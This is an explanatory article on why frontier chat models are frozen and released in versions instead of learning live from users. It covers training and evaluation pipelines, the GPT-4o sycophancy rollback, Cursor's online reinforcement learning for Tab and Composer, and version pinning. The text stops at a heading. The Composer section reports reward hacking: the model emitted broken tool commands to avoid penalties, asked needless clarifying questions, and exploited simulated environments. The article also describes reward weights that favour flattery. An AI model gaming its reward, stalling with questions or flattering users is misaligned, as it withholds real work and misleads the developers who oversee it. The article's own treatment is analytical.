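# Why frontier chat models are not updated continuously from user traffic

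## How chat models are trained, frozen and replaced

ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are chat models, programs that reply to whatever a person types. Their users constantly give signs of how well a reply served them, such as clicking thumbs-down, rephrasing a question or leaving a chat halfway through. The companies behind the most capable models, known as frontier models, collect many of these signs but usually do not use them to change a model that is in service. They follow a practice called fixed release, in which they train a model, freeze it, test it, release it and replace it weeks or months later. The alternative is live learning, in which a company would keep changing the model within hours or days, based on how people respond to it.

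Live learning is attractive because a frozen model can make the same mistake on Tuesday that thousands of people corrected on Monday. Some critics argue that nobody can rely on a constantly changing model, test it properly or defend it against sabotage. Others think the changes are unnecessary because a model can work from notes and documents without new training. Knowing what companies do now helps in judging between these objections, and their practice is more complicated than never letting a model learn from its users.

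### Weights, checkpoints and rewards

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to predict the next word. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates training with an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". At first the model's predictions are close to random. The training software adjusts the weights slightly so that the likely words score higher, and it repeats this across millions of sentences. A saved copy of the weights is called a checkpoint. To freeze a model, a company picks one checkpoint, copies it to its servers and stops adjusting the weights.

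This first stage, pre-training, produces a model that continues text well but does not yet behave like an assistant. It learns to do so in post-training, which OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on ideal responses written by people or existing models. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses to a prompt, a scoring system gives each one a score, called the reward, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

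OpenAI builds the reward from several signals, including whether an answer is correct, is safe, follows the company's published rules for model behaviour (the Model Spec) and pleases users. The simplest way to combine such signals is a weighted sum, R = c₁r₁ + c₂r₂ + …, where each r is the score on one signal and each c is the weight the company gives it. OpenAI did not publish its own formula, but it did say that the relative weights shape the result. In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. The honest answer gets the higher reward if only accuracy counts. Adding approval at half the weight of accuracy gives the honest answer 1.10 and the flattering answer 1.15, so training now favours flattery even though the accuracy signal has not changed.

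### One update, from training to release

OpenAI calls its regular revisions of ChatGPT's models "mainline updates". GPT-4o arrived in ChatGPT in May 2024, and by the start of May 2025 the company had released five major updates to it, about one every ten weeks. The updates dealt with personality and helpfulness, and the model kept the name GPT-4o throughout.

An update starts with many small changes to the training process. OpenAI tests these separately, then combines them into a single candidate for release. The combined model can still perform badly even if each change tested well, as the company found in April 2025 when it had to withdraw an update that flattered users.

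The candidate then goes through a series of checks. Offline evaluations, which are prepared sets of test questions, cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Experienced staff also talk at length with the model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations test mostly for direct harm that a malicious user could do with the model's help, but also for bad answers on subjects such as suicide and health. If a model might be at the frontier, OpenAI assesses whether it could contribute to cyberattacks or biological weapons, and asks people inside and outside the company to attack it in search of weaknesses (red teaming). The last check is an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the candidate, the rest keep the current model, and the company compares thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

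Not all of these checks could stop a release. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI measured hallucination (the confident statement of falsehoods) and deception mainly to track its progress. After the April withdrawal, it committed to treating such faults as grounds for blocking a launch. It also planned to add an "alpha" phase in some cases, in which volunteers would try a candidate model early.

### How user traffic reaches the weights

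User traffic enters this cycle by three routes. The broadest is batch training on user data, in which a company stores conversations and later uses them to train a separate candidate model. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations unless they opt out. OpenAI excludes data from business customers and from developers who use its programming interface (the API) by default. When a person corrects one checkpoint, the correction helps to train another, and the person sees the result in a later release, if at all. OpenAI's article gives no figure for the length of this delay or for the share of conversations used in training.

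Ratings provide a second route, because a company can turn them into a reward. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 included an additional signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. During reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses that no user has rated. The usual solution is a reward model, a second network that learns from past ratings to predict how people would rate new responses. OpenAI did not describe its method, but if it used a reward model, it trained GPT-4o on predicted ratings of the new responses. When a user rates a response, OpenAI may also use the whole conversation in batch training, even if the user has opted out.

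The third route is the A/B test. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, used it at scale before the launch described in *Grok 4.1* (2025). From 1 to 14 November 2025, xAI sent a growing share of live traffic to preliminary builds without announcing it, and ran continuous blind comparisons with the model then in service. The new model won 64.78% of them. xAI says it used other AI models as graders for training. By its account, it used live traffic to evaluate the builds, and it does not claim to have trained them on the results.

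An A/B test does not change a model's weights, but it helps decide which weights all users will get. If a company picks the better-liked candidate for every release, its models will move towards whatever people like in a short trial. A/B tests still shape models less precisely than rewards do, because a test with a million participants produces only one decision, whether to release the model, while a reward acts on every response the model writes in training.

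Chat models do learn from their users, then, with a delay and through the company's hands. What they do not do is learn live.

### The live-learning loop

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, compares the two arrangements by means of an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. In the present arrangement, as Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) sets it out, programmers use the same frozen CodeBot for months while the developers gather feedback, train a second version and evaluate it. In the live arrangement, programmers accept, reject or correct CodeBot's suggestions and the weights change in response, for as long as the product is in service. With the machinery filled in, the two run like this:

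| Step | Fixed release with batch training | Live learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One checkpoint answers users for weeks or months | One checkpoint answers users for hours or days |
| 2 | The company stores conversations and ratings | Software records each reaction with the response that drew it |
| 3 | Staff select and clean the data for a later training run | Software turns the reactions into rewards straight away |
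| 4 | Engineers train a separate candidate, along with other changes | Software computes new weights from the checkpoint in service |
| 5 | The company runs its full set of evaluations and an A/B test | Any test has to fit into the time before the next update |
| 6 | The company releases the candidate and announces a version | The new weights go into service and the loop returns to step 1 |

CodeBot's live version is an extreme case because it has no test between updates. A company could run a short automatic test before every change of weights, and its model would still be learning live. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, already trains on its users' reactions at roughly this pace.

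It also matters little whether the software alters the running model or a copy of it. Suppose a company trained a copy each night on that day's ratings and deployed it the next morning. For users and safety testers, that would be live learning, because each day's use would change the model they met the next day.

A live loop trains a checkpoint on users' reactions to its own responses, which engineers call on-policy data, so the reward reflects the model's current behavior. Stored conversations come from an older checkpoint, whose faults the candidate may no longer have. But the live loop also creates feedback, because new weights produce new responses, users react to those responses, and their reactions change the weights again.

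### What can change while the weights stay put

People who use a chat model for long enough will often feel that it has got to know them. It may have done so without any learning in the sense that matters here. What the model computes is the probability of a reply given everything in front of it:

P(reply | system prompt, memory notes, retrieved documents, conversation; weights)

Everything before the semicolon is text, which the model reads afresh each time. Only training changes what comes after it.

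Memory features change the text given to a model, not its weights. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, explains that Anthropic's model Claude appears to remember a user because software stores information from chats in a separate database and consults it when needed. Telling the model that it did a good job has no effect on its weights. Retrieval is similar. Software finds a web page or an uploaded file and adds the relevant passage to the model's input. Newer "persistent" assistants also use stored context. Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI* describes OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, agents that continue a task after the user has left and retain information from earlier sessions. Retaining information this way does not require new weights.

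An operator can delete a bad note or document, which ends its influence on later replies. But when a model learns something bad in training, what it learned is spread across weights that also serve other purposes, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that nobody knows how to remove it reliably.

A company can change the system prompt, the standing instructions it places before every conversation, even faster. OpenAI edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night to tone down its April 2025 update. On Monday it began restoring the previous checkpoint, which took around 24 hours.

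Other software around a model can also alter its behaviour. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists the router that directs requests, the classifiers that screen for unsafe content and the logic that picks each word from the model's probabilities. Changes to these occasionally produce small differences in output from identical weights. Answers to the same question can also differ by chance, since a model selects its words partly at random. A change that a user notices from one day to the next is therefore very weak evidence of further training.

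When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it put a router in front of several models to decide which one should handle each request. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, this router was "continuously trained on real signals", including when users switched models and how often they preferred one response to another. The router only chose between models, so a bad update could send a hard question to a weak model but could not change how any model answered. OpenAI seems to have been willing to let user behaviour train a small component with a narrow job while it kept the chat models on the ordinary cycle.

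### What the companies say they do

Anthropic has made the firmest commitment, telling developers that each model ID, the name their software uses to request a model, refers to one fixed set of weights and that any updated version gets a new ID. This guarantee does not cover the aliases that some older models have, which move to the latest version. Anthropic's other documents fit the same pattern. For example, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports evaluations that the company ran on that model before releasing it in May.

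At the launch of GPT-5, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "not a model that continuously learns as it's deployed", IEEE Spectrum reported. For later models, the evidence is the pattern of releases. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list separate, dated launches for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which reached the main chat window from 7 October 2026, and for GPT-6.1 Terra, which reached the sections for longer tasks and coding on 26 October. But names in ChatGPT are less reliable than Anthropic's IDs for telling whether a model has changed. On 16 October, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Pro had become faster and better at using tools, but kept the name and did not say whether the model's weights had changed. The five updates to GPT-4o had also shared a name.

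Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, described today's systems in February 2026 as trained, "kind of frozen and then put out into the world", Asianet Newsable reported. A month earlier, Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, quoted him as saying that continuous learning "has not been cracked yet". Google's researchers have published designs in which some weights change during use. One of them, Titans, pairs a large frozen core model with a small memory module that updates itself. But Hassabis made these remarks more than a year after Titans was published in December 2024, so its existence doesn't indicate that Gemini works that way.

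The evidence on xAI is less direct. xAI's *Grok 4.20* lists that model under build names containing 0304 and 0309, which look like dates five days apart in March. If they are, xAI can replace a build within days, but that would not show that user reactions drove the change. According to xAI's *Release Notes*, the name "grok-voice-latest" began to point to version 3.0 of its voice model on 14 October, and software that used the name switched automatically. The company, by then called SpaceXAI, had also bought Cursor, a business with experience of live learning. It nevertheless launched its next general model, Grok 4.5, as an ordinary numbered release in July 2026, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

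The evidence on Meta and DeepSeek is too thin for a firm conclusion. Meta released Muse Wonder as a named model in October 2026, in the same week as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to thezvi's weekly newsletter (*AI #190*). A named release is consistent with a fixed model but doesn't prove that the model is fixed. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, offers its models' weights for download. A downloaded copy doesn't change, but this doesn't show what the company runs in its own chat service.

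Anthropic rules out changes to the weights behind a model ID, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have said their systems do not learn continuously in service, and xAI's and Meta's releases appear to be fixed. None of these statements amounts to a policy against live learning. Altman and Hassabis both described continual learning as something general intelligence needs and present systems lack, and Hassabis said he would like to have it. In those remarks, neither attributed its absence to safety, consent or the quality of user feedback. Those explanations come largely from people outside the companies.

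## The case for learning from live use, and the coding tools that do it

Supporters of live learning think that a model's most useful lessons come after its release, when companies stop training it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, accuses them of "throwing away the most valuable data". He argues that a model has to be in use to encounter the inner workings of real organisations, the jobs people want done and the mistakes it tends to make on them. He says, without giving a source, that 30 to 50% of an AI company's computing power goes to inference (running finished models to answer users), and complains that this work does almost nothing to improve the models. He compares today's models to a brilliant graduate student whose teachers set endless classroom case studies and forbid internships.

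The case studies in this comparison correspond to simulated tasks. Companies give a model problems that software can mark, and use the marks as rewards. Patel thinks automatic marking is not enough, because the model must also be able to attempt the same task repeatedly. A thousand copies of a model can try one programming exercise, each with its own copy of the code. They cannot all practise buying the same item on Amazon, because Amazon would detect the bots and block them. A company can build an imitation shop, but Patel sees no way to build an imitation lawsuit, start-up or election campaign. Such work takes months or years, and nobody can rerun it with one decision changed to see whether it mattered, so he concludes that a model has to learn this kind of work by doing it.

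He accepts that skills from simulated tasks might carry over to this kind of work, and calls that an open question. He also considers whether a model could keep its experience in its context instead of updating its weights, but doubts that this would scale.

"Throwing away" is an exaggeration, since batch training carries some of what deployment reveals into later models. The case for live learning therefore depends on what it adds to batch training, which is slower. The most detailed answer comes from Cursor, which has tried live learning in its code editor with built-in AI models. The editor was still called Cursor when the company published this work, and became Grok Build on 30 November 2026, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

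Cursor argues for learning from real users because people are hard to simulate. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that companies train coding models mainly in simulated environments, where the computer is fairly easy to simulate convincingly but the programmer is much harder. A programmer may give vague instructions, change her mind or reject working code because it doesn't fit the rest of her project. A company can train another model to play her part, but any error in the imitation affects the model that learns from it, and learning from real users removes that source of error.

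Federico Cassano, who led research on Cursor's Composer 2 model, gives a related reason in *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview published by the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital. He says a model in training can sometimes detect that its environment is simulated, and then tries tricks that earn a higher reward there. Some of what it learns may therefore be about the simulation itself.

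### Cursor Tab: learning when to show nothing

Cursor first used live learning on Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next change to her code. The model runs whenever she types a character or moves the cursor. If it is confident enough, the editor shows its prediction as a suggestion, which she can accept by pressing the Tab key or ignore. Jain reported in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025) that the model was handling over 400 million requests a day by September 2025.

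Wrong suggestions are distracting, and even a more capable model would make some, because the code sometimes contains too little information for anyone to know what the programmer will do next. In those cases it is best to show nothing. GitHub Copilot, a rival tool, used a separate filter to do this. Parth Thakkar, who examined Copilot's software in 2022, found that it calculated a score from 11 features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Cursor wanted the model that wrote the suggestions to learn when to show nothing, without a separate filter.

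It did so through the reward. Suppose Cursor wants the model to show a suggestion only when the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. In Jain's illustration, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for showing the suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = 0.75p − 0.25 + 0.25p = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance has an average reward of 0.15, which is more than the zero for showing nothing. One with a 10% chance averages −0.15, so the model does better to hold it back. If acceptance brings a reward of A and rejection a penalty of B, the break-even chance is B/(A + B). Doubling the penalty to 0.5 would raise the threshold from 25% to 40%. Cursor's real reward is more complicated because it also depends on the size of a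 suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

### From rewards to new weights

Cursor uses these rewards to update the model's weights, with a formula called the policy gradient. In reinforcement learning, the policy is whatever chooses the actions, which here is the Tab model.

∇θ J(θ) = E[ ∇θ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a) ]

| Symbol | Meaning for Cursor Tab |
|---|---|
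| θ | The model's weights |
| s | The state: the user's code at the moment of the request |
| a | The action: a particular suggestion, or no suggestion |
| π(a \| s, θ) | The probability that a model with weights θ takes action a in state s |
| R(s, a) | The reward for that action in that state |
| J(θ) | The average reward that a model with weights θ earns |
| ∇θ | The gradient: the direction in which to change the weights so that the quantity after it rises fastest |
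| E | The average over the states users are in and the actions the model takes there |

For each suggestion shown to a user, the software works out which small changes to the weights would have made that suggestion more likely, then multiplies those changes by the reward. An accepted suggestion has a positive reward, so its changes make similar suggestions more likely. A rejected one has a negative reward, which reverses the changes and, in Jain's example, makes them a third as large as those for an accepted one. The software averages the changes over many requests and adjusts the weights once, by a small amount, in the resulting direction.

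Showing nothing receives a reward of zero, so it has no direct effect on the weights. It can still become more common because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one. When training makes a bad suggestion less likely, it makes the alternatives, including showing nothing, more likely.

The logarithm makes the formula practical. To calculate J directly, Cursor would have to consider every suggestion the model could make and how users would respond to each. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability multiplied by the gradient of its logarithm, so the software can instead average over the suggestions that users actually saw. It can compute π from the model and read R from the record of what the user did. Unlike a simulation, it doesn't need a theory of why the user did it.

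### Why the data has to be fresh

The average in the formula is valid only for actions taken by the model with its current weights. Once Cursor updates the weights, its existing records describe an earlier model. Suppose a checkpoint offers an unwanted comment in 1,000 out of 10,000 requests, and an update cuts this to 50. Training on the old records again would push against the comment as hard as before. The records would also contain very little about whatever the new checkpoint offers instead. Engineers can correct for small differences by giving some old records more influence than others, but the correction becomes less reliable as the two checkpoints differ more.

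On-policy data for the next step can therefore come only from users of the newest checkpoint, so Cursor has to deploy a checkpoint after each step. In September 2025, it took 1.5 to 2 hours to deploy one and collect users' reactions. The mathematics requires only that the data match the model, so the interval depended on how fast Cursor's systems worked, and Jain thought they could become much faster. At average traffic, Cursor would receive about 33 million requests in two hours, so even a short interval gave it a lot of data to learn from.

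The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If users had accepted 30 out of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 out of 79, and the number they rejected would fall from 70 to about 49. Most of the improvement would then come from showing programmers fewer unwanted suggestions, rather than from writing better code. That is still a benefit in a tool that interrupts people all day.

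The figures are Cursor's own, and Jain did not give the original acceptance rate. The results show that live learning can work in a product with heavy traffic. But Jain did not compare the new model with one trained later, in a single batch, on the same reactions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from learning live.

### Composer: a larger task and a five-hour loop

Composer is Cursor's coding agent, a model that carries out a request over many steps by reading and editing files and running commands. Cursor began updating it from live use too, and described the method in March 2026. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (words or fragments of words) from users' interactions with the current checkpoint. Cursor records what people do in the editor and converts those records into rewards. It then updates all the model's weights, tests the new version and deploys it if the results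 are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

The tests are meant to catch regressions, where the new checkpoint does something worse than the old one. One is CursorBench, which Cursor's research team describes in the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Its tasks come from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers and are larger and vaguer than those in public tests. The median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public tests, and the median description is only 390 characters. The team also built tests of how a model handles ambiguous requests, interruptions and questions that it should answer without changing the code. Jackson and colleagues do not say which tests besides CursorBench a checkpoint has to pass in the five-hour cycle.

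Fresh data also matters because rewards from user behaviour are noisy. Cursor therefore needs large batches of interactions to make any progress. According to Jackson and colleagues, training on data from an older checkpoint would make progress harder and would be more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor A/B tested the results on Composer 1.5 behind Auto, the setting that lets the editor choose a model for the user. The share of edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response latency fell by 10.3%. Cursor did not publish the test's size or length, the starting values, or any margins of error. The gains in user satisfaction are small, but a company that can repeat the process several times a day may be able to accumulate them.

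These measurements also share a weakness, because the A/B test probably measured things close to what Cursor had trained Composer to improve. Cursor derives part of the model's reward from its edits and looks for signs that users were happy or unhappy. The test is therefore good evidence that the training worked as intended, but much weaker evidence that the reward captured what programmers need. Two faults that Cursor found in Composer show how rewarded behavior can differ from what programmers need.

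### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Composer uses tools by writing commands in a fixed format, and sometimes it writes one that doesn't work. Cursor originally discarded these cases from the training data, so a broken command could never receive a negative reward. As a result, Composer learned to produce broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1 and a task has a 20% chance of success. A real attempt then scores −0.6 on average, while a broken command adds nothing because the case is discarded. Cursor had given Tab a similar zero for showing nothing, but intentionally, so that the model would hold back poor suggestions. In Composer, it had accidentally let the model avoid a penalty by issuing broken commands. Jackson and colleagues call these commands deliberate, but training can produce such a habit without anything like a decision to cheat.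 Cursor fixed the fault by keeping the broken commands in the data and counting them as negative examples.

The other fault was harder to recognise because it looked like considerate behaviour. Composer could lose reward for a bad edit but not for asking the user a question, which contained no code to judge, so it learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Cursor wanted it to ask when a request was ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that the incentive to ask never reversed, however rarely the model edited. Without a correction, Composer would have made far fewer edits. Cursor noticed the trend while monitoring Composer's behaviour and changed the reward to stabilise the rate of editing, but did not publish the new formula.

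Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live learning gives a model more to exploit, because every step between the user's action and the final reward can contain a mistake. But they conclude from these episodes that the resulting tricks are harder to get away with than in a simulation, where cheating just earns a higher score. Cheating in live use annoys people who are trying to get work done, and their reactions alert developers to the problem.

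This argument is persuasive for faults that users notice and engineers can count. A programmer who asked for an edit and got a fourth question instead knows that something is wrong, and Cursor can plot the share of replies that contain edits. The argument is less persuasive when the trick pleases the user. Jackson and colleagues' argument is conditional on a reward that "truly captures what users want", and in both episodes the reward did not.

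Reward hacking also occurs in simulated training, so it is not a reason to prefer simulation outright. While training Composer 2 in simulated sessions, Cursor's researchers saw the model begin leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and they added rewards to correct such habits. Cursor also reported that training on synthetic tasks had made Composer 2.5 more prone to reward hacking, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). In live learning, however, paying customers encounter these faults while the company is still finding them.

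### What Cursor still does in simulation

Live learning is only a small part of Composer's training. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that helps Cursor run its models, calls it the "cherry on top" in the Sequoia Capital interview. Composer 2 gained most of its skill from further training on code and reinforcement learning in simulated Cursor sessions. It scored 61.3% on CursorBench, up from 44.2% for Composer 1.5, and Cursor's researchers credit those two stages for the improvement.

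A simulation can give a model many attempts at the same task. If 14 out of 16 attempts succeed, the task is manageable and the other two attempts were poor. But a real user makes a request once and gets one response. If she rejects it, the cause might be a bad response, an impossible request or her mood. Cursor can average out some of this uncertainty, but only by collecting a lot more data.

Live learning is also slow and can be unpleasant for users. Expensive chips sit idle while Cursor waits for new reactions from users. A strange experiment that would only waste computing time in a simulation wastes somebody's working day in the product. Cassano calls it the paradox of the approach that a model has to be good before users can make it better. People will not use a bad model for long enough to teach it, so a company can't use the method to build one from nothing.

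Users typically react to Composer's suggested edits within an hour, but agents increasingly work for several hours before anyone looks at the result. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as tasks get longer, because users will be judging finished work. Cassano says that Cursor is shortening the time between checkpoints for now but will eventually have to lengthen it.

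Cursor's later announcements emphasise other methods. According to The Indian Express, Cursor attributed Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, to larger-scale training, harder simulated environments and 25 times as many synthetic tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, which announces a model built jointly with SpaceXAI, credits trillions of tokens of data from Cursor's editor and reinforcement learning in constructed environments, and does not mention live learning. For Grok 4.7, Cursor used a longer run of reinforcement learning, weighted towards problems that take many hours. Cursor may still be updating models from live use. But although it has the most experience with that method, it also uses its users' data in ordinary batch training, which it presents as a major ingredient of its newer models.

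### Learning more from a single session

On-policy self-distillation might reduce the need for millions of reactions. In this technique, a model that has gained useful information during a session acts as teacher to the same model without that information. Patel hopes that by the end of 2027 an AI system will be able to work alongside someone for a week, receive a thumbs-up and transfer what it learned into its weights. He points to self-distillation because a single thumbs-up provides very little information about which of the week's decisions were good.

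*Scaling up Continual Learning* (Malde, 2026) describes the procedure. The model first attempts a task without help. The software then gives a second copy of the model a hint and calculates how likely that copy would have been to choose each word of the attempt, and which words it would have preferred. Training moves the unaided model towards the hinted copy's preferences. This method needs only one attempt and provides feedback on every word, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning provides one score for the whole attempt. Cursor used a similar method in training Composer 2.5. When the model tried to use a tool that didn't exist, the software inserted a reminder of the available tools and trained the model towards what it would have done with the reminder.

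Ronak Malde, the founder of Trajectory, which aims to help other businesses improve their AI agents from use, includes the technique's failures in his account of it. In models with around 120 billion weights, training became unstable on tasks that involved 50 to 100 tool calls. The teacher kept steering the student back after it had already diverged, and the student learned to fill its work with words like "wait" and "but". Hints can also give away too much. When one hint revealed that the answer to a sum ended in 000, the model worked backwards from those digits instead of solving the problem.

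Malde reports that Trajectory found remedies and that a model trained this way beat one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of long office tasks, but he gives no scores. Trajectory collects data continuously but trains on it offline in batches, then uploads the new model. Malde calls this "pseudo-continual learning" and thinks a complete system for immediate learning is still far away.

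### Why coding suits live learning better than chat

Cursor's results come from a setting with unusual advantages. Tab has the most of them, and open-ended chat has the fewest:

| | Cursor Tab | Composer | Open-ended chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model decides | Whether to show a small edit, and which one | How to carry out a programming request | How to respond to almost anything |
| What the company can observe | Whether the user accepts it | Whether edits survive and whether the user complains | Some ratings and follow-up messages, but rarely what happened next |
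| When it finds out | Almost at once | Usually within an hour | At once, much later or never |
| Time between checkpoints | 1.5 to 2 hours | About 5 hours | Usually weeks or months |

A narrow task makes it possible to define a sensible reward. Everyone who uses Tab wants roughly the same thing from it, and Patel points out that it learns this one objective from all its users because a single person's sessions contain too little data. But people use a chat model for homework, legal letters, grief and jokes, so a shorter answer may be an improvement in one conversation and a failure in another.

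Coding also leaves evidence of whether the model's suggestion worked, because the program runs or crashes and the programmer keeps the edit or deletes it. An accepted edit can still contain a hidden bug, but later use of the code may expose it. When a chat model gives a user poor advice about a rash or a pension, the user may thank it and leave, and the company will probably never learn what happened.

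Tab's software can average out the noise in individual reactions because it makes the same decision millions of times. Chat companies have enormous traffic, but most of it lacks this repetition. Parts of a chat product can still have it, such as OpenAI's router for GPT-5, which made one simple choice over and over. Requests for code in a chat window may also be suitable for learning from live use if the company can see whether the code works.

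Patel thinks live experience matters most for work that nobody can simulate, such as running a business or winning a court case. But the best published results for live learning are in programming, which Jackson and colleagues consider one of the easiest kinds of work to simulate. A lawsuit is hard to learn from live for the same reasons it is hard to simulate, since the verdict arrives once, months later, after thousands of decisions that might have caused it.

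## The case for fixed releases: reliability, accountability and consent

A company that freezes a model can test the same weights its customers will use. Customers can build products on the model without worrying that its behavior will change next week, and if it gives someone a harmful answer, investigators can examine the same model that gave it. If its replacement turns out worse, engineers can restore the old one, as OpenAI did in April 2025. Live learning weakens these assurances even when all users are honest and all their feedback is accurate, because the model keeps changing. It also trains the model on people's conversations within hours, which leaves them little time to object.

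The companies have made only the reliability argument, in their advice to developers. The arguments from accountability and consent come mostly from outsiders.

### Pinning a version

Developers usually reach a chat model through an API and name the model in each request. Pinning means choosing a name that always refers to the same checkpoint, instead of an alias. It lets developers decide when their products change models.

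Suppose an insurer wants a model to sort customer letters. Its programmers collect 500 old letters, adjust their instructions until a fixed version of the model sorts nearly all of them correctly, and put the product into service. When a new model comes out, they test it on the same letters while the old one stays in service, and switch if the results are good enough. OpenAI recommends this kind of comparison, covering speed and cost as well as the answers. OpenAI's *Model optimization* warns that behaviour changes from one dated version to the next, so developers have to keep measuring. If the model learned continuously from users, the insurer's test results might describe a version that no longer existed by the evening.

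The large suppliers differ in how firmly they promise that a model will stay the same. OpenAI offers dated versions, called snapshots, to keep a model's behaviour consistent. Anthropic promises not to change a model's weights or configuration. Its older model IDs end in a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. Those since version 4.6 have no date and look like aliases, but are just as fixed. In 2025, Anthropic's *Models overview* recommended aliases for experiments and specific versions for finished products. Google says only that its stable Gemini models "usually don't change". It points its "latest" names to each new release after giving two weeks' notice by email.

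Gabe Goodhart, who works on open AI models at IBM, says customers expect that "if it worked yesterday, it should work today." He thinks continual learning could produce models that adapt to each person, but worries that they would behave inconsistently from one user to another.

Pinned versions are eventually withdrawn. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it withdraws a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews, though safety or legal concerns can shorten any of these. It scheduled the original GPT-5 snapshot of August 2025 to shut down on 11 December 2026, after 16 months. The GPT-4o snapshot of August 2024 is due to shut down on 14 January 2027, but OpenAI announced that date only three months ahead. Developers who pin a version still have to deal with change, but they get a date for it and can test the replacement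 first.

### ChatGPT's changing behaviour in 2023

The best-known evidence that updates can upset users' work is a comparison of two snapshots. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same tests to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. GPT-4's results moved in both directions:

| What GPT-4 did | March 2023 | June 2023 |
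|---|---|---|
| Correctly told prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Wrote code that ran exactly as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| Wrote code that ran once the extra text was gone | 52% | 70% |
| Gave an opinion when a survey asked for one | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Directly answered questions it was supposed to refuse | 21% | 5% |
| Answered medical exam questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |

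The code results show how an improvement can break a product. The June version solved more of the programming problems, but it put formatting marks around its code that make the code display neatly in a chat window. A person would barely notice the marks, but a program that ran the answer without removing them would fail.

Most of the argument was about the prime-number result. In the first version of the study, every number tested was prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering yes. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, reported a second test with 500 composite numbers. The March version nearly always guessed that a number was prime and the June version that it was composite, so neither seemed to be checking whether the numbers were prime. The article concluded that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but that nothing in the study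 suggested a loss of capability.

Chen and colleagues added 500 composites in a revised version, which produced the figures in the table, and the large drop remained. But they drew these composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where more than half of composites are even, whereas the newsletter had excluded numbers with any factor below 30. Someone who rejected every number ending in an even digit or a 5, and called all the others prime, would score about 84% on the revised test, the same as GPT-4 scored in March. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 used such a shortcut, but it shows how the March version could do well on one set and badly on the other without being good at identifying primes. The June version called almost every number composite, usually without showing its working, even though it was told to think step by step.

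The study is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 became less capable. Zou thought it very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. The study is much better evidence that behaviour changed, and reliability depends on behaviour. Between March and June, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers to survey questions about opinions changed, whereas asking the same version twice produced different answers only 2.8% of the time in March and 7.0% in June. Average scores can hide such changes. GPT-4's medical score fell by about 4 points, but 12.2% of its answers were different, because it had corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

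AI as Normal Technology accepted that knowing an ability still exists is little comfort to a frustrated user whose old instructions no longer bring it out. Willison (2023), a software developer who doubted that GPT-4 had got worse, still objected to the lack of release notes and asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform with undocumented changes.

Chen and colleagues compared two frozen models, not a model learning live, so they showed that occasional updates can also break things. But a developer who had pinned the March version could keep using it for a few months, and the researchers could compare the two versions only because OpenAI had kept both available.

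### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

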